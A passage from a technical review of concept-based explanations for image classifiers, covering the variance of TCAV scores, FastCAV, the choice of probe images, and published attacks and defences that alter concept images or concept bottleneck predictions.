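| Income network, hidden layer, "male" | 0.96 → 0.30 | 0.93 → 0.49 | 1.02 → 0.14 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.52 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.24 → 0.01 |

The difference of means comes closest to the prediction. Hinge loss, which trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), is the default in the original TCAV software. On ResNet-50, the variance of its concept vectors fell by only 37% with 30 times as many examples. One possible reason is the random order of the training examples, which adds noise however many there are. A curve fitted over such a limited range could also appear to level off when the variance is still slowly falling. Either way, users of the default classifier can't count on a random set ten times as large to make concept vectors ten times as stable.

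In further tests on the income network, the variance changed with the layer, the scaling of the activations, the strength of the penalty and the optimiser, but it still fell as $N$ grew. A value of $N$ that works for one network may therefore be too small for another.

### Why the score can stay noisy

A photograph's sensitivity is a fixed gradient multiplied by the CAV, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. The TCAV score, however, uses only the sign of each sensitivity. For a zebra photograph whose sensitivity converges to a clearly positive value, a wrong sign becomes less likely as $N$ grows. But if the sensitivity converges to zero, the estimates get closer to zero as $N$ grows and remain equally likely to be positive or negative.

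These flips don't cancel out over many photographs, because every photograph in a run shares the same CAV. Suppose that, of 100 zebra photographs, 70 always have a positive sensitivity, 10 always have a negative one, and 20 are borderline. If the borderline ones flip together, the score alternates between 0.7 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.0005 if they flipped independently. Real cases lie in between, but the correlation between the flips doesn't shrink as $N$ grows, so this part of the variance doesn't either.

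The problem is worst when the chosen layer feeds straight into a linear output. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and the score can only be 0 or 1. For a concept with no real effect, the score would be 0 in about half the runs and 1 in the rest.

Sensitivities of exactly zero are probably rare in practice, but those close to zero also cause trouble because they keep changing sign until the scatter of the CAV becomes smaller than they are. For ResNet-50 with logistic regression, the fitted variance of the score is $0.0396/N + 0.00134$. The standard deviation falls from 0.073 at $N = 10$ to 0.038 at $N = 300$, and on this curve it would never go below 0.037. For "female" in the income network, with hinge loss, it falls only from 0.36 to 0.27, which makes a single run nearly useless because the score ranges from 0 to 1.

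Wenkmann and Garreau say that the variance of the score stays roughly constant in most settings, but several of their curves fall substantially. With the difference of means on one BERT layer, the standard deviation drops from 0.21 to 0.04, and the fitted curve levels off at almost zero. A plateau is still a risk, and its height depends on the network, the layer and the type of classifier.

### Dividing a fixed budget

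Averaging the scores from $s$ independent runs divides the variance by $s$. If the user can afford $R$ random examples in total, each run gets $N = R/s$ of them, so more runs mean noisier CAVs. Inserting this into the fitted curve gives

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{N} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}$$

The first term is the same however the user divides the random examples among runs, and the second falls with every extra run. On the ResNet-50 curve above, one run with 300 random examples gives a standard deviation of 0.038, while 30 runs with ten examples each give 0.013. Wenkmann and Garreau found the same trend when they divided 2,000 random examples among more runs. Because of the extra fits, twice as many runs take about 1.5 times as long.

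Their advice therefore depends on the use. For applications that use the CAV itself, such as steering a model's behaviour or removing a bias, they recommend the difference of means, fitted once with as many random examples as possible. For TCAV scores, such as those used to rank concepts, they recommend averaging several runs with a modest $N$. They don't say how large "modest" is, but a user can choose the number of runs from a short trial. If the scores in the trial have a standard deviation of 0.04, the average of 16 runs would have a standard deviation of 0.01.

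*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) disputes the advice to split the budget. Noisier CAVs give the wrong sign more often, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose every photograph in a class has a true sensitivity of 0.1, and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of random examples per run. One run with 2,000 random examples almost always gives a score of 1. The average score is about 0.84 with 20 runs of 100 examples, and about 0.62 with 200 runs of ten. Two laboratories with the same data and budget could therefore get stable scores that disagree, because they divided the random examples differently.

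Their alternative fits one CAV with the whole budget and replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. Each photograph contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is its sensitivity and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A sensitivity near zero contributes about 0.5, so a small change in the CAV can no longer turn a 0 into a 1. $\alpha$ sets the curve's steepness, and a very large $\alpha$ brings back the original score.

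Assuming that the CAV has a normal distribution, Schnoor and colleagues derive two values of $\alpha$. With the first, a single CAV gives the same average as the multi-run method with no more variance, so it must also share that method's bias towards 0.5. The second turns each contribution into the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive. Switching to the smooth score can save the extra fits, but the results can't be compared directly with published TCAV scores. Users who keep the original count should still average several runs.

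### Replacing the classifier with an average

Whichever score the user chooses, a large study needs many CAVs, and fitting a classifier for each one is slow. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, do away with the fitting. If $D_c$ is the set of concept pictures, $f(x)$ is the activations of picture $x$, and $\hat{\mu}$ is the average activation over the concept and random pictures together, their vector is

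$$v \propto \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} \big(f(x) - \hat{\mu}\big)$$

The CAV is a vector of length one that points from the overall average of the concept and random pictures to the concept average. If the concept pictures average (3, 1) and an equal number of random pictures average (1, 1), the overall average is (2, 1) and the CAV is (1, 0).

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that the FastCAV vector, before scaling, has the same direction as the difference of means but is shorter. The $1/N$ result for the difference of means therefore also applies to FastCAV. *ConEx* (2026), a method that produces heat maps for individual concepts, also computes its CAVs as a difference of means.

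FastCAV matches an SVM only under strong conditions. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume equal numbers of concept and random pictures, and normally distributed activations in each group, with the same spread in every direction. The FastCAV direction then matches Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse covariance matrix. With equal spread, this multiplication changes only the vector's length.

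The last step relies on an older result that an SVM gives the same direction as Fisher's discriminant computed from only the support vectors, the examples that determine the SVM's boundary. When there are far more activations than pictures, most examples become support vectors. In the last layer of ResNet50, 77% of the concept pictures and 98% of the random ones did, so the two methods should give similar but not identical directions. The cosine similarity between them, averaged over layers and concepts in ResNet50, was 0.837, corresponding to an angle of about 33 degrees.

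When the conditions fail badly, FastCAV can miss a concept that the SVM finds. At one layer of the image network ViT-B/16, an SVM separated concept pictures from random ones with 95% accuracy, while FastCAV's accuracy was 55%, barely better than guessing. The two accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in nearly two-thirds of those.

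### What the shortcut saves

FastCAV adds up $n$ lists of $d$ activations, which takes $O(nd)$ operations. Solving an SVM exactly takes $O(\max(n,d)\min(n,d)^2)$. For 120 pictures and the 100,352 activations in ResNet50's last layer, FastCAV needs about 12 million operations and the exact SVM about 1.4 billion, ignoring constant factors. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with a faster SVM trained by stochastic gradient descent, which takes $O(Tnd)$ operations for $T$ passes through the data.

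In reported timings on eight image networks, with 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones per CAV, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than the SVM, and at most 63.6 times faster. These figures seem to come from the last layer before the output. Averaged over several layers of ResNet50, FastCAV took 1.1 seconds per CAV and the SVM took 135.4, about 123 times as long. On RegNetY, whose layers average 1.9 million activations per picture, the SVM runs over all layers exceeded the four-day limit. At that network's last layer alone, the SVM finished, taking 312 seconds per CAV compared with 6.1 for FastCAV.

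A study of 10 concepts with 30 random sets each, at one typical layer of ResNet50, would need 300 CAVs. Computing them would take 40,620 seconds (about 11.3 hours) with the SVM and 330 seconds (5.5 minutes) with FastCAV. With the 500 random sets that Kim and colleagues typically used, the times would be 7.8 days and an hour and a half. These times exclude computing the activations of every picture, which both methods also need.

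The absolute times call for caution, however. In a smaller rerun in the same paper, the SVM took only 2.9 seconds per CAV on ResNet50, and FastCAV took 0.016. At those speeds, the study of 300 CAVs would need about 15 minutes with the SVM and 5 seconds with FastCAV. The speedup is even larger, but few people would change their method to save 15 minutes. Ridge regression, a standard linear method with a direct solution, took 0.31 seconds per CAV in the rerun, or about 90 seconds for the whole study.

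The time saved matters more for studies that were previously impractical. Schmalwasser and colleagues used FastCAV to follow texture concepts while a ResNet50 trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). After every epoch, they computed CAVs at four layers with 100 random sets per layer, or 36,000 CAVs per concept. At 135.4 seconds per CAV, one concept would take 56 days, compared with 11 hours at 1.1 seconds.

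### Whether the faster vector is also more stable

Schmalwasser and colleagues also report that FastCAV is more stable than the SVM. They computed CAVs for the same concept with 30 random sets and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of CAVs. On ResNet50, the average was 0.816 for FastCAV and 0.400 for the SVM, which correspond to angles of about 35 and 66 degrees. For vectors of length one, the total variance equals one minus this average, so it was 0.184 for FastCAV and 0.600 for the SVM.

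Part of this gain is built into the method. The concept pictures stay fixed in the test, and new random pictures affect FastCAV only by moving the overall average. The SVM fits a new boundary each time, and its training adds noise. A method that ignored the random pictures and always returned the concept average would get a perfect similarity of 1, but that average would be a poor CAV because it would include everything striped pictures share with all other pictures.

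Much of FastCAV's lead in stability also comes from comparing it with an unstable SVM. In the rerun on ResNet50, the average similarity was 0.398 for the SVM, 0.602 for ridge regression, 0.652 for logistic regression and 0.791 for FastCAV. FastCAV is still the most stable of these methods, but switching from the SVM to logistic regression closes nearly two-thirds of the gap, although logistic regression is slower than the SVM.

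None of these similarities shows that a CAV is correct. Testing that requires networks whose use of concepts is known, so Kim and colleagues trained some on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each picture had a caption written on it, either the class name or a random word. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each one relied on the picture and how much on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements.

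Schmalwasser and colleagues instead compared FastCAV's scores with the SVM's. They used a program to find concepts automatically, then compared the scores for the four most important concepts in each of three classes. FastCAV's scores were higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.10, and all the scores were above 0.5. Less noise in the CAV could explain this, since noise pulls scores towards 0.5, but the correct scores aren't known, so we can't tell which method's scores are closer to them.

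The choice of random pictures can also introduce an error that repetition won't reveal. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues point out that the expected difference of means is $\mu_c - \mu_r$, where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for the concept and $\mu_r$ is the average activation for whatever the user counts as "random". Replacing everyday photographs with pure noise changes $\mu_r$ and therefore the CAV, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of the new direction more precise. As a worst case, they manipulated CAVs in a small image classifier to push the sensitivities of three classes towards signs chosen in advance.

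Their formula for the covariance of the difference of means shows how much variation the 30-set test leaves out:

$$\text{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_r}{n_r} + \frac{\Sigma_c}{n_c}$$

Here $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_c$ describe the spread of the random and concept activations, and $n_r$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of pictures. Because the test keeps the concept pictures fixed, it measures only the first term. If both groups have the same spread and 60 pictures each, drawing new concept pictures as well would double the variance.

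## How explanations change with the images chosen to define a concept

Averaging a TCAV score over many random sets reduces one source of noise, but every run still uses the same concept images. These labelled images, called the probe data set, usually come from whatever collection is available, and choosing different ones can give a different explanation of the same network. Some researchers have measured what happens when a user swaps one reasonable probe data set for another. Others have altered the images on purpose to see how misleading an explanation they could produce.

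### One network, two collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two probe data sets to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" or "cornfield". The data sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are parts of Broden and have labels for the objects in each picture.

For their simplest explanation, Ramaswamy and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the objects in the picture, and took the concepts with the largest weights. For hockey arenas, these were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For cornfields, "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and only 0.5% of ADE20k's, and the researchers suspect that differences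 like this cause much of the disagreement.

They found the same problem with NetDissect, a method that labels single neurons with the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels when the images came from ADE20k than when they came from Pascal. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

For TCAV, the comparison covered 32 fairly common concepts, each with one vector from ADE20k and one from Pascal. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.087 (0.078 in the paper's text), an angle of about 85 degrees, so they were almost perpendicular. Yet each vector detected its concept well in its own collection. Given one picture with the concept and one without, the vector scored the one with the concept higher 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal.

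The cause may be the same as in the earlier striped-fabric example. If dogs mostly appear on sofas in one collection and on grass in the other, the first "dog" vector will partly represent sofas and the second will partly represent grass. Some of the difference may also be sampling noise, and comparing vectors from two halves of ADE20k would show how much.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe data set that resembles the network's training data. They admit that this is difficult, because few large data sets have concept labels.

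### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the bathtub" suggests that the network recognises bathtubs and uses them to recognise bathrooms. This is doubtful if bathtubs are harder to recognise than bathrooms. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the features of a standard image network. They scored concepts and classes by normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the right pictures first and adjusts for how common those pictures are.

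The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they are used to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts that another explanation method ranked as most important for it, which ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because all of the scene network's layers were trained to recognise them, whereas each concept was learned by only a linear classifier on fixed features. But taking those features from a scene network instead made no significant difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

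In a study with 125 online participants, they also tested how many concepts people can handle. Participants marked which concepts were present in a picture, then guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. With 8 concepts, they spotted 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per picture. With 32 concepts, they spotted 56.8% and took a median of 46.2 seconds. They guessed the class correctly about 64% of the time with either 8 or 32 concepts, compared with 60% for people who saw example pictures instead of concepts.

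Ramaswamy and colleagues put the upper limit at 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Prediction accuracy did not drop between 8 and 32, so the study doesn't identify a point where explanations stop working. A limit would also reduce the computation needed for robustness tests. NetDissect uses all 1,197 Broden concepts, and testing 32 instead would reduce the number of concept vectors to fit by a factor of 37.

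### Layers, entangled concepts and position

Even with a fixed probe data set, the meaning of a concept vector can differ from its label. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studies three ways this happens. It uses Elements, a synthetic data set built for the study, whose images contain simple shapes with chosen colours, textures and positions, so the concepts that determine each class are known. Generating an image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older data set of rendered 3D shapes. This speed matters when each experiment needs its own version of the data.

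They began with layers. Let $f$ be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, and $a$ the activations at the earlier one. Two concept vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ from these layers are consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

This means that a step along $v_1$ always has the same effect as a step along $v_2$. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step of $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a real network. With a single ReLU, for example, adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves it at zero, so no single $v_2$ fits both cases.

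TCAV scores from different layers can therefore disagree. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" seemed to raise the score for solid red squares at one layer and lower it at the next, although the network encoded shapes well at both. To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers whose TCAV score was above the average for random vectors. If $p$ is the share of such layers, the consistency score is $|2p - 1|$. It is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they split evenly.

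The average score was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Complete disagreement was rare, but 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. In those cases, a user who tested only one layer could easily have reached the opposite conclusion by testing a different one. Testing ten layers instead of one takes about ten times as much computation, which is practical with a fast method such as FastCAV.

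A concept vector is entangled if it also responds to another concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on images in which colour and shape were independent, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in the second network than in the first, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The second network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not use colour. But a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle could also classify them all correctly, since everything red in its training images was a triangle. Testing the network on red striped squares would check this more directly.

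The last property is the concept's position in the example images. An image layer's activations form a grid, so a concept vector has a part for each region of the image, and the length of each part shows how much weight that region has. When the example images had stripes only on the left, most of the vector's weight was on the left. For the class "striped triangles on the left", such a vector got a high TCAV score, while one made from stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. A user who happened to collect off-centre examples could therefore miss an important concept. The same effect can also be used to check whether a network treats a concept differently in different places.

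Nicolson and colleagues also applied their checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, using 70 images per concept and 30 random sets. With random skin images as the negative examples, the concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. So they also used negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, and found that the choice of negatives could change a vector's meaning substantially. For example, a vector for "irregular streaks" fitted against lesions without streaks may mostly represent streaks of any kind. To detect this, they recommend checking that the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" streaks point in opposing directions.

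### Changing the concept images on purpose

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, searched for small changes to the concept images that would make the explanation misleading. Ideally, an attacker would maximise the difference between the explanations before and after the change. Brown and Kvinge write down this goal but replace it with a simpler one. For each concept image $x_i$, they look for a perturbation $\delta_i$ that moves its activations as close as possible to a chosen point $\mu$:

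$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| f(x_i + \delta) - \mu \big\|$$

Here $f$ gives the activations at the attacked layer, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. In the untargeted attack, $\mu$ is the average activation of 1,000 unrelated images, so the concept images' activations come to resemble those of random images. In the targeted attack, $\mu$ is the average activation of another concept's images, so that "corgi" images produce a vector for the texture "honeycombed".

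Suppose the pictures used to define the concept "stripes" average (3, 1) and the random ones average (1, 1). The difference of means, (2, 0), points along the first axis. If an untargeted attack moves the concept average to (1.2, 1.3), the difference becomes (0.2, 0.3), which points mostly along the second axis. The pictures still look striped to the user, but the vector now represents something else.

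The search needs 20 gradient steps for each of 40 images, or 800 gradient computations per attacked layer. It never refits the concept vector, and the attacker doesn't need to know which explanation method the user has chosen, as long as it fits a linear classifier to the images. For a difference-of-means vector, a direct attack would take about as much computation. The average sensitivity is then the dot product of the class's average gradient with that vector, so the attacker could push each image's activations against the average gradient. This target is more exact, but the attacker must know the method and the class.

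The attacker must be able to read and alter the concept images and must have a copy of the network or a similar one. Users who download a shared collection are the most exposed, because one altered set can affect every later analysis that uses it. An auditor who takes new photographs and keeps them secure is much safer. Brown and Kvinge describe an attacker who wants to discredit a good stop-sign classifier by making "red" look unimportant or "blue sky" look important.

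They measured importance by average sensitivity instead of the share of positive sensitivities. The table gives this average for stripes and zebras at four layers of the image network InceptionV1. They repeated the attack seven times, targeting a different layer each time, and the last row gives the range.

| Concept images | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
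| With Gaussian noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Attacked | 0.17–0.37 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.19–0.35 | 0.18–0.44 |

The attack lowered the average TCAV score at every layer, even when it targeted a different layer. Each average covers 70 sets of random images, so repeating TCAV with new random images does not protect against the attack. Every repeat uses the same altered concept images, so the scores are all wrong in the same way.

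In the targeted attack, "corgi", "dumbbell" and "bubbly" all became more important for the class "honeycomb" at every layer tested. Perturbations made for InceptionV1 also lowered the importance of stripes in two other kinds of network, at all but one of the layers tested. At one layer, however, the attack barely changed the importance of "scaly" for green snakes.

Gaussian noise, which involves no search, also changed the results. In the table, it lowered the average from 0.90 to 0.62 at mixed3b but made almost no difference at mixed4a and mixed4b. The effect was clearer on feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a neuron. Here, a concept vector also steered the image towards stripes. Brown and Kvinge measured the distance between sets of such images. Two runs with different clean examples were 0.26 apart. The attack produced images 1.39 and 1.34 away from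 the two clean runs. Noise produced images 1.21 and 1.14 away, about 86% as far, so most of the damage on this measure did not require an attacker. Blurry or grainy photographs might cause similar problems, but artificial noise alone is not enough evidence to conclude that.

### Three remedies and their costs

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) move each concept example and each random example slightly before fitting the vector, in the direction that raises the score of the class the network already predicts. This tends to separate the two groups, which makes them easier to classify. They then average the vectors from ten linear classifiers. The method adds one gradient computation per example and nine classifier fits.

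Soni and colleagues tested the vectors by using them to retrieve images. In the network VGG16, a vector for "fins" retrieved 18.35% of shark images with the standard method and 76.83% with theirs. For "tail", the standard deviation of the share of cat images retrieved, over 50 random seeds, fell from 20.85 to 6.4 percentage points. However, if the network classifies a picture of fins as a shark, their method's alteration makes the picture's activations more shark-like. The vector may then retrieve more sharks because it better represents sharks rather than fins. They also measured the gain in stability across random seeds and did not test altered concept images.

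Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should Be Uncertainty Aware*, estimate how uncertain each concept value is and give less weight to uncertain concepts. Their method, U-ACE, takes concepts as words and uses CLIP to judge how well each word fits an image, so it needs no concept labels. For each image $x$ it computes a list of concept values $m(x)$ with error ranges. It then finds the concept weights $w$ that minimise

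$$\beta \sum_x \big(y(x) - w \cdot m(x)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_k \epsilon_k^2 w_k^2$$

where $y(x)$ is the network's class score, $\epsilon_k$ is the average error for concept $k$, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants fitted to the data. A concept with twice the error pays four times the penalty for the same weight. The method also gives an error range for each weight. In a small test with coloured images, most other methods gave the wrong importance to "red" when the probe data set contained no red images, while U-ACE returned a wide error range.

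Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal with about 730 concepts. They ranked the concepts by importance and divided each rank by the number of concepts. The average difference between the two collections was 0.41 for TCAV, 0.32 and 0.33 for two other methods based on CLIP, and 0.19 for U-ACE, which is still a shift of about 140 places.

Some of the improvement could come from pulling uncertain weights towards zero, which makes any two explanations more alike. To check quality, Piratla and colleagues compared each method with a regression on human concept labels, and U-ACE came closest to it on both collections. But that regression changed by 0.41 between the collections, so it is a poor ground truth. U-ACE takes little compute because its weights have an exact formula. Its main drawback is that it depends on CLIP but does not model CLIP's errors.

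In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) address the disagreement between layers by building one vector for the whole network. They train a small network for each layer to compress its concept vectors to a common length, then one network to align vectors for the same concept and another to merge them. Decoders turn the merged vector back into one for each layer. They ran this on four A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, whereas an ordinary concept vector needs only a linear fit.

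GCAV's training directly penalises variation in the TCAV score between layers, so lower variation is expected. For the concept "dotted" and the class zebra in GoogleNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. When He and colleagues removed the terms that keep the merged vector close to the originals, every score became about 0.5, which is consistent across layers but uninformative. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, some of the variation that GCAV removes is real information about the network.

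He and colleagues also tried the targeted attack in one case study, altering "dotted" pictures to resemble "striped" ones at a single layer of GoogleNet. At that layer, the ordinary score for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the ordinary score rose by 61.77%, from 0.46 to 0.75, and the GCAV score by 42.63%, from 0.37 to 0.53. The attack still moved the average GCAV score past the neutral 0.5. The test favours GCAV because the attack targeted one layer and GCAV combines many. An attacker who knew about GCAV could target all the layers together.

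### Why the target of the search matters

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) replace the concept vector with a region. Striped pictures may form different clusters in a layer, such as one for zebras and another for tigers, that no flat boundary can separate from pictures without stripes. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore fit a curved boundary, using 200 examples with the concept and 200 without. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

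The TCAR score measures whether the network's activations show the concept in images of the class, while TCAV's measures whether the concept raises the class score. On MNIST, TCAR scores had a correlation of 1.00 with the true share of each class's images that contain the concept, compared with 0.60 for TCAV. This comparison naturally favors TCAR, because it is based on whether the concept is present, and a network can detect a concept without using it to predict the class.

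To test robustness, Crabbé and van der Schaar altered the test digits by up to 0.1 per pixel and recomputed the correlation. The correlation stayed at 0.99 when they altered 20% of the digits, then fell to 0.97 at 50% and 0.90 at 100%. They conclude that the explanations are robust to adversarial perturbations in this setting.

Their search, however, looked for the alteration that changed the network's prediction most, not the one that changed the explanation most. Suppose a digit has two activations of 1 and 0.55. The prediction depends only on the first, and the digit counts as having a loop if the second is above 0.5. An attacker may change each by 0.1. A search that targets the prediction changes only the first activation, so the loop remains and the explanation looks robust. A search that targets the explanation instead lowers the second to 0.45, which removes the loop without changing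 the prediction.

In a real network, the two usually overlap, so the MNIST result is still some evidence of stability. But the correlation can also miss large changes. The correlation with the true shares would still be perfect if every score of 1 fell to 0.6 and every score of 0 rose to 0.4. The test also used the same concept examples throughout, so it does not cover the attack on concept images. Soni and colleagues likewise altered test images until the network misclassified them, as the table shows.

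| Test | Images altered | Target of the search | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Kvinge | Concept images | Activations near a chosen average | Average sensitivity |
| He and colleagues | Concept images | The same, at one layer | TCAV score |
| Soni and colleagues | Test images | A wrong prediction | Distance from the concept vector |
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | Test images | A changed prediction | Correlation with true shares |

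A direct test of concept regions need not require much more computation. Crabbé and van der Schaar define a smooth measure of how strongly an image's activations resemble the concept examples, and its gradient can guide a search that keeps the predicted digit fixed. With 20 steps for each of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, that would take 200,000 gradient computations per concept on a very small network. Searching over the 400 concept examples is harder because every change to them can move the boundary, which the tester would have to refit to see the effect.

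## Small input changes that alter a concept bottleneck model's explanation

The explanation from a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is its list of predicted concepts. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes to an image that alter this list but not the label. Their search targets the explanation directly, unlike the test of concept regions on MNIST.

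In one example, a slight change to a knee x-ray raises the predicted value for bone spurs to a very high level without changing the severity grade. A doctor who relied on the concepts might prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem that doesn't exist, and couldn't detect the error from the grade.

Such attacks are possible because many sets of concept values lead to the same label. Suppose the score for a bird species is 2 × "curved beak" + 1 × "black wing". If an attacker lowers "curved beak" by 0.4 and raises "black wing" by 0.8, the score stays the same. Even if the score fell, the label wouldn't change as long as that score remained the highest of any species.

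### Removing, adding and replacing concepts

As before, $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept values and $f$ turns those into a label. The attacker has a copy of the model and looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} G\big(g(x), g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \text{argmax}\, f(g(x+\delta)) = \text{argmax}\, f(g(x))$$

Each pixel value may change by at most $\epsilon$ and must stay between 0 and 1. The equation on the right keeps the label fixed. $G$ measures how much the concept list has changed, and Sinha and colleagues define it differently for each of three attacks. They count a concept as present if its predicted value is at least 0.5. The erasure attack maximises the number of present concepts that drop below 0.5, and the introduction attack maximises the number of absent concepts that rise to 0.5 or more. The confounding attack maximises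 the sum of these two numbers.

Suppose an image starts with "striped" at 0.9, "four-legged" at 0.8 and "spotted" at 0.2, and the attack changes these values to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. This erases "striped" and introduces "spotted", so the confounding total is 2.

A gradient search can't optimize a count like this directly, because the count changes only when a concept value crosses 0.5. Sinha and colleagues therefore push the concept values themselves up or down, and add a term for the score of the original label. Each step moves every pixel value by 0.0001 in the direction given by the gradient. The search stops if the label changes or a pixel reaches the limit.

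Erasure takes a separate search of up to 1,000 steps for each present concept. If 500 birds had 20 present concepts each (an invented figure), that would be up to 10 million gradient computations, or about 28 hours at 100 per second. Confounding handles all of a bird's concepts in one search of up to 5,000 steps, so the same 500 birds would take up to about seven hours at that rate.

### How often the attacks succeeded

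Sinha and colleagues attacked models for handwritten digits, birds and knee x-rays. The bird pictures come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee models use the same ten concepts as Koh and colleagues' model. For the digits, Sinha and colleagues created 12 concepts, with one for each digit, such as "is 4", and two for curved and straight lines.

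They also compared ways of training the bottleneck. Sequential training fits $g$ to the concept labels first and then fits $f$ without changing $g$. Joint training fits both at once, so errors in predicting the final label also affect the concepts. Their hybrid method trains only $g$ for the first half of the run, then trains both $g$ and $f$ at a lower learning rate.

The 500 test images drawn from each data set exclude any with a wrong label or poorly predicted concepts. The table shows the share of targeted concepts that erasure removed and the overlap between the concept lists before and after confounding. The overlap is the number of concepts in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

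| Training | Removed, digits | Removed, birds | Removed, knees | Overlap, digits | Overlap, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Joint with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Hybrid with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.54 |

A control search that did not target the concepts removed at most 4% of them, so erasure succeeds because of that targeting. For knee concepts, which have continuous values, a concept counts as removed if its value changes by more than 2.

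The introduction attack on the jointly trained bird model added new concepts equal to 33% of the number originally present, while 92% of the original ones remained. For digits, the attack added 114%, but this is only about two or three concepts because a digit has just two or three to begin with.

Joint training gave the highest erasure rates on all three data sets. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training makes concepts more likely to pick up chance correlations with the label. But confounding changed the knee concepts by an average of 1.06 after sequential training and only 0.57 after joint training, and the training methods hardly differed for introduction on birds.

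The size of the input changes is harder to judge because the reported settings are inconsistent. The limit for birds was 0.2, or 51 of 255 brightness levels, compared with 8 in Brown and Kvinge's attack on concept images. For digits and knees, Sinha and colleagues give limits of 30 and 10, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. They also report a thousand steps of 0.0001, which can move a pixel by at most 0.1. Raising the bird limit from 0.2 to 0.4 should therefore make no difference, yet erasure success rose from 65% to 99%. At least one reported setting must differ from what they ran. The results show that the concepts can change without the label changing, but not that the input changes are too small to see.

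### Training the model on attacked images

The defence, which Sinha and colleagues call robust concept learning, adds altered images to the training. It solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_{f,\,g} \sum_i \Big[ \gamma L_Y(x_i) + \lambda L_C(x_i) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_C(x_i + \delta) \Big]$$

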